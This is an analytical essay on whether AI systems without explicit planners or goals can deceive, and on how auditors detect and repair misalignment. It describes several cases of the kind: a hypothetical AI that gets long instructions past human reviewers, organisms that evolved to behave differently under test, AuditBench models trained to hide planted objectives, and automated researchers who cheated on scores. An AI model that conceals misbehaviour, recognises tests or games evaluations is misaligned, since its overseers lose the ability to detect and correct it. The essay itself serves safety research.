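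The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays come from people checking the instructions, but the AI can't think about that. It has no memory of cases where someone rejected its output, so it extrapolates from the rest and estimates a chance of more than 1% that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years. When its attempts to understand the delays keep stalling, it translates the situation into an abstract graph, a method that has worked on other problems. The graph has a point for each staff member and numbers for how carefully each one checks. The AI searches the graph and finds a solution, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen short requests first, and the long instructions then get past the reviewers.

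Each step is a useful habit. Training an AI never to look at a problem from another angle would make it much less capable, and a filter for deceptive thoughts wouldn't normally flag a graph. Soares concludes that deceptiveness comes from the fact that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's objectives, combined with a general ability to exploit useful facts, rather than from a simple property of the AI's thoughts.

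He calls the story implausible and too specific. It is also not an example of misalignment without search, because the AI in it has objectives and finds its solution by brute force. The story supports a narrower conclusion about entanglement, that a system can deceive people even if no single component is deceptive.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a better example of deception without a planner. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they reproduced. After every mutation, his program measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Eventually, organisms evolved that stopped reproducing in the test environment and resumed outside it.

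No organism had to plan this. The program deleted mutants that reproduced quickly everywhere, and mutants that were slow everywhere left few descendants, so any mutant that was slow only in the test had an advantage. The search happened in the selection process, so this is a case of displacement. But the organisms themselves behaved misleadingly, and someone who inspected one for an intention to deceive would have found none.

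### Coordinated failures and accidents

The commenter who described the prisoner also explained why it matters whether failures are coordinated. Suppose a prison has five layers of security, each of which stops 90% of attempts. An inmate who just wanders through open doors has a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of getting past all five, but an inmate who plans can arrange for all five to fail at once. If systems without search failed only by accident, like the wandering inmate, ordinary precautions would work much better against them.

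Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how consistent the errors of AI models are. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. If it alternates between 100 and 120, each part is 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these cases. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.)

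The researchers tested models from the summer of 2025 or earlier (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, errors were less consistent on the questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half, errors were also less consistent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

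Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

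Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. In the example where bias and variance each contribute 100 to the error, averaging ten answers would cut the variance to 10 and the incoherence from 50% to about 9%. But averaging can't help after an agent has already acted, for example by deleting a file.

In their summary, Hägele and colleagues call the results a piece of evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals that developers didn't train for. Their example is an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They add that systems might still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that developers did train for.

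*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), a LessWrong post by RobertM, argues that the measurements don't support this conclusion. The measure ignores how large the errors are, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent even though it hardly ever errs. The post also notes that in another model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions. And a schemer that behaved well during testing would look friendly and incoherent, because the tests would reveal only its unintentional mistakes.

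One of the study's co-authors replied that a schemer counts as a consistent failure because it reliably brings about an outcome that nobody wants. This is true once the schemer acts on its goal, but a developer wants to detect it before then. The co-author also apologized for sloppy wording in the summary, which the team revised, and called the result about longer tasks extremely robust.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers a different possible explanation for that result, which is that a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the available answers than a short one. The scatter would then be a property of the questions rather than the models. A further commenter noted that variation can be a sign of skill. In some games, the best strategy is to choose moves at random with the right probabilities, and the measure could count that as incoherence.

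For systems without search, the study's main limitation is that it measures only outputs. A system without a planner can still fail consistently. A lookup table gives the same answer to the same input every time, so all its errors are consistent and its error-incoherence is 0. Barnett's lander heads for red ground on every flight, and the agent that followed the wrong bot also failed in a consistent direction.

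These failures could also occur together without any coordination. If a company installed the red-seeking program in 1,000 landers, every one that saw a red crater would head for it. Safeguards can fail together in the same way. If five AI monitors are copies of one model that misses 10% of attacks, they will all miss the same 10%. An attack then has a one in ten chance of getting past all five, instead of the one in 100,000 chance it would have if the monitors failed independently.

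Even a system that really is incoherent need not be weak. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, had suggested earlier that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an invented scale, an organization with 1,000 units of capability that wastes 90% of them still applies 100, twice as many as a perfectly coherent rival with 50. Large companies are often far less coherent than small ones, but they still change the world more.

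Establishing that a system has done harm doesn't require knowing how it works inside. If an AI agent broke into a company's network and deleted records, investigators could trace the damage to the agent without knowing whether it contained a search process or a stored goal.

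## What a refutation would do to detection and auditing

An auditor has to find a misaligned tendency before it does harm, whereas investigators can follow the logs after the damage. If a system contains a planner with a stored goal, she can hope to read the goal in one place, use it to predict what the system will do in untested situations, and replace it with a better one. Without that structure, she might still infer from the system's choices what information it has about its environment, but she couldn't predict from that how the system will use the information.

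The 2019 definition of "mesa-optimizer" requires the system to represent its objective explicitly, which suggests that an auditor could extract the objective from the network and check it. In objecting to the term, Barnett wrote that this becomes a lot harder if networks have no clean, explicit objectives. He would call an objective explicit only if someone could extract it easily, and he predicted that extracting a coherent one from a human brain would be very difficult. In his lander example, none of the three thruster rules specifies an aim. An auditor could still work out that the lander heads for red ground by reading the rules together, but she probably couldn't do that with a million rules.

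### Retargeting the search

The most ambitious use of agent-like structure is a proposal in Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) to align an AI system by editing it directly. The proposal assumes that the system has learned a concept close to what its developers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. It also assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search process that can accept different goals. With good enough tools for examining the network, the developers would then:

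1. Find the internal concept that matches the aim they want.
2. Find the search process.
3. Set the search process's input to that concept.

In the driverless taxi, an engineer would find the route finder and the system's representation of "the place the passenger asked for", then connect the two. The taxi's previous destination wouldn't matter.

Wentworth lists several complications. Developers might have to compose the aim from several of the system's concepts, and they would probably have to repeat the procedure throughout training, because a misaligned system could otherwise emerge before they applied it. They would still have to choose a good aim. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong aim could be fatal. But the method would remove the problem of a system learning a different goal from the one its developers intended.

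Commenters on Wentworth's post mostly discussed how much of a system's skill depends on its goal. One pointed out that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the skill lies in generating those plans, and changing the goal used to choose among them might have little effect.

The reply used A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. In a maze, the estimate can be the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring the walls. If the exit is three squares across and four up, the estimate is 5, and the same formula works for any other exit. Shortcuts like this depend on the environment and still work when the goal changes.

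Other shortcuts don't carry over to a new goal. Another commenter imagined asking Stockfish, the chess program, to maximize the largest number of pawns it has at any point in a game. Its rules of thumb for judging who is winning would be little help, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted system might therefore have the right goal but be much worse at achieving it, which matters if its rivals keep their specialized skills. Someone else replied that pursuing human values inefficiently could still be good enough, as long as developers retargeted all the relevant systems.

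A general refutation would remove the search process that the proposal relies on. Entanglement would leave the search in place, but with no separate input for developers to set. Displacement could even make retargeting easier. Where ordinary software does the searching by testing a model's attempts, a developer can redirect the search by changing the tests. (If the search took place during training, she would have to train the system again.)

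Wentworth suggests that if his assumptions fail, the system might not be very dangerous, since dangerous intelligence might need this kind of search process. A general refutation would undermine that reassurance by showing that systems can reliably steer the world without such a process.

The commenter who doubted that search would matter much also preferred methods that still work with poor interpretability tools. In debate, where AI systems criticize each other in front of a judge, a debater that could see only which of its opponent's neurons were active might still point out that the opponent was thinking about making pathogens. Retargeting the search can't use such partial information.

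### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Auditors would lose less from a refutation if they could never have identified a system's goals anyway. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behavior or from its internals.

Rajcic and Søgaard examine a behavioral measure by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behavior by supposing that it is optimizing something. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so a wandering mouse is doing as well as it can. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that better definitions can deal with such cases. They are more concerned about which goal to attribute to the mouse. It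 might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its path through the maze fits all of these. The calculation also becomes intractable when several agents respond to one another, as when two mice race for the cheese and each one's best move depends on the other's.

Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, even within one system, so looking inside the mouse doesn't settle the matter. A goal can also depend partly on things outside the mouse. For example, the mouse may reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow.

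Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals can be detected from a network's internals by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple tasks. They then trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither classifier did better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

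This result is weak evidence for their conclusion, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both multiply it by −6. No straight line separates the first pair of settings from the second. A nonlinear classifier could learn the pattern in this small case, but a larger network has far more equivalent settings. Yet it is easy to tell the two kinds apart by giving each network the number 1 and checking whether it outputs 6 or −6. Auditors normally study activations, which show what a network computes on particular inputs, and Bush and colleagues used them to find the Sokoban agent's plans.

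The argument about which goal to attribute is stronger, though auditors can often do without a complete answer. An auditor who wants to know whether the mouse will chew through a power cable doesn't need to know whether it wants cheddar or mozzarella. If two candidate goals would lead to different kinds of harm, she can test them separately, for example by putting a yellow block in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measurements can be useful in suitable settings. Their argument is best read as a warning that one goal may fit every test while another determines what the system does afterward, as with the lander whose landing pads all happened to be red.

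Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without assuming that the systems have internal goals. An auditor could do this whether or not the conjecture is true. But a simulation covers only the situations someone puts into it, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that how people use AI will keep changing.

### What 3,000 tests can establish

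Suppose that an auditor gives a system 3,000 random tests and it passes all of them. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

She can therefore be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The calculation doesn't depend on how the system works, but it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will face and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

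However, an average failure rate can hide individual heuristics that fail often. If the system consists of 1,000 unrelated heuristics, each handling a thousandth of all situations, 3,000 random tests give each heuristic three tests on average and leave about 50 untested. A heuristic that fails every time has a 5% chance of escaping notice, and one that fails a tenth of the time has a 74% chance. To show that each heuristic fails less than once in 1,000 uses, the auditor needs 3,000 tests for each, or 3 million in all.

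Even that gives her 95% confidence only in each heuristic separately. If all 1,000 of them failed once in 1,000 uses, about 50 would still pass every test. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, she needs roughly 9,900 tests for each, or almost 10 million in total.

A large developer could run 10 million automated tests, which is partly why niplav could hope to check nearly every circuit. But running 3,000 tests on each pair of heuristics would take about 1.5 billion tests. The auditor also has to know where one heuristic ends and the next begins, which may be impossible in a network with a fractured representation. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is also not very reassuring, because a system that handled a million requests a day could stay just below it and still fail nearly 1,000 times a day.

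A unified aim would make testing far more efficient. If the same desire to please customers governed how a system handled refunds, complaints and sales, an auditor could learn something about all three by testing any one of them, and all 3,000 tests would help answer a single question. But such a system may also have a reason to behave differently when someone is watching.

### Hidden and scattered misbehavior

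AI systems could be hard to audit because their misbehavior is hidden or because it is scattered. Misbehavior is hidden if a system with a unified aim conceals it, much as a bookkeeper who steals, and who knows when the auditors are coming, may leave no trace in the accounts they check. Misbehavior is scattered if it consists of many unconnected faults, like the mistakes of 1,000 honest clerks who each get something different wrong. The clerks hide nothing, but the auditors may never reach the one whose mistake matters most.

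Testing is a poor way to detect hidden misbehavior. A system that misbehaves whenever it fails to recognize a test will fail about 30 of 3,000 tests if it recognizes 99% of them, and the auditor will easily catch it. If it recognizes 99.99%, it has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000, even though it would misbehave every time in real use. Another system might misbehave only when it gets an opportunity that no test offers.

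A general refutation would make this kind of concealment less likely, because deliberately deceiving an auditor usually requires an aim and some planning. An optimist could reasonably say that this is most of what matters. Test results would then be fair samples of later behavior, and a system wouldn't save its worst failure for when it could do the most damage. Developers could collect reports of failures and fix them one by one, much as airlines learn from incidents. Because every copy of a model is the same, a fault found in one could be fixed in all of them.

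The pessimist replies that an auditor learns much less from finding a scattered fault. Investigators who catch the bookkeeper learn why money is missing from every account, but finding one clerk's mistake teaches them nothing about the other 999. Auditors have to find each scattered fault separately, and perhaps repair it separately too. The rarest faults will mostly appear after release, and a single one could cause a disaster.

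A system without a planner can also pass tests it should fail. Ofria's simulated organisms reproduced slowly in the test environment because his program deleted those that reproduced quickly there. If developers retrain an AI system every time a test catches it misbehaving, they may select for faults that the test misses, whether or not the system contains a planner. So a refutation would reduce concern about deliberate concealment, but not about concealment that comes from selection.

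On balance, auditors who fear a single catastrophic betrayal should welcome a general refutation, but those who must certify that a system is reliable everywhere might find their job harder. Neither group should welcome entanglement, because an entangled system could still plan to deceive them.

### Finding tendencies that someone planted

Auditors already have methods that don't require them to find a search process or a stored goal. Researchers can test these methods by planting a tendency in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its training scored answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective.

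People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built many more models to audit. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior by training the model either on example conversations or on fictional documents describing it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

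The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and they ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The success rate rose to 58% with the best tool, which had another AI model write varied opening passages for the target model to continue as plain text.

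In one test, an investigator had to find a very specific planted behavior. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this by talking to the model. It then used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A single rule could produce the behavior, so the investigator did not have to find a planner.

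Tools that examine a model's activations were less useful. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they made results slightly worse on average. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then given the stronger training, with an average success rate of only 22.2%, even with ten guesses per run. Training had made these models harder to audit by penalizing confessions, which is another way selection can produce concealment.

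These results probably overstate how well the tools would find scattered faults. Each model had one planted behavior, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a network. They say behaviors that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

### A trait that affects many behaviors

Research on "emergent misalignment" gives auditors a reason for hope, because it shows that faults in unrelated areas can have a common cause. Researchers train a language model to behave badly in one narrow area, and it then behaves badly in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or bad advice. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

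To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 candidates that had become more active after the bad training. They tested these by steering, which means adding a feature's pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it. Adding one of the ten features with the strongest effects made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

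The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that training it to give bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. Those characters also do other bad things, so the misbehavior spreads.

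A persona in this sense is a pattern that affects how a model responds across many subjects, not a search process or a goal that a planner could pursue. It would be useful to an auditor even if the model contained nothing else resembling an agent. Among the models that Wang and colleagues examined, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

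When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already much more active, but an auditor who relied on behavioral tests would have missed the change because the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misbehavior appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Later work suggests that GPT-4o is not a special case. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases and could bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes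 earlier findings that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same internal direction. This is some evidence against Rajcic and Søgaard's worry that the same tendency could look completely different inside each network, although models that start from the same base have an obvious reason to be alike.

Common causes can also reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. If one trait influences 1,000 heuristics, the auditor can learn something about all of them by measuring the trait or by testing a few of the heuristics. Faults in a system without agent-like structure may still share a cause. The pessimist's argument requires that they don't, which a refutation wouldn't establish.

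But these experiments don't show how much of a system's misbehavior such traits could explain. Training on different bad examples led to different patterns of misbehavior, and none of the patterns matched a single feature. Wang and colleagues also say that their task was fairly easy, because they already knew what misbehavior to look for, it was common, and they could compare the model before and after a short period of training. When the researchers left out the prompts designed to reveal misalignment, the persona features still ranked among the 100 that had increased most, but the researchers don't know whether an auditor without those prompts could tell which features cause harm. The experiments show that an auditor can find a useful structure without looking for an agent, but nobody has shown that these models lack agent-like structure, so we don't know whether the method would work on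 a system without it.

### Repairing failures that developers can measure

Once an auditor has found a fault, developers may be able to fix it without understanding what caused it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, a different subject, reduced the score to 0.5%. They warn that other kinds of misalignment might be harder to correct.

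*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested repair on a larger scale, with AI systems as the researchers. It covered ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, and shared their results. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the AI researchers couldn't train the model on a stronger model's answers.

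The score measured how much of the distance to a perfect result a method covered on each of three to five benchmarks:

(score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

For example, training that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 covers half the distance to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that covered 0.9 of the distance on two of them and none on a third would score zero. This rewarded methods that reduced the failure in several forms.

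For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The selected methods still helped when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the AI researchers worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Repairs therefore seem able to generalize beyond the cases used to design them if those cases are varied enough.

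The study also included 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the people covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the AI researchers, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the best AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. A separate check found that the AI researchers had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but none of those attempts became a reported result.

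This approach doesn't require the model under repair to have a search process or a stored goal, but it does require a way to measure the failure. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach, because without a benchmark the AI researchers have nothing to improve. A fault that appears once in a million uses will almost never show up in a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to forecast which failures are likely to appear next, and developing better estimates of rare risks. The gap would matter more if a refutation meant that faults were more scattered.

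### Reading a model's written reasoning

Auditors can also read what a model writes while it works on a problem. This is especially useful when the search is spread over many passes, because they may be able to see a plan develop in the text.

Developers may not be able to rely on reading a model's reasoning for long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although the company's own evaluations found the new model better aligned. OpenAI concludes that auditors need additional techniques.

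Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of a looped transformer, a design that runs activations through the same layers more than once. They feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily saying that looping had made Astra itself harder to monitor. With enough loops, a model's number of layers would no longer limit it, and it could do more of its search before writing anything. The part of the search that is now in the text could then move into the network, where an auditor would find it harder to follow even if the search had all the parts that the conjecture predicts.
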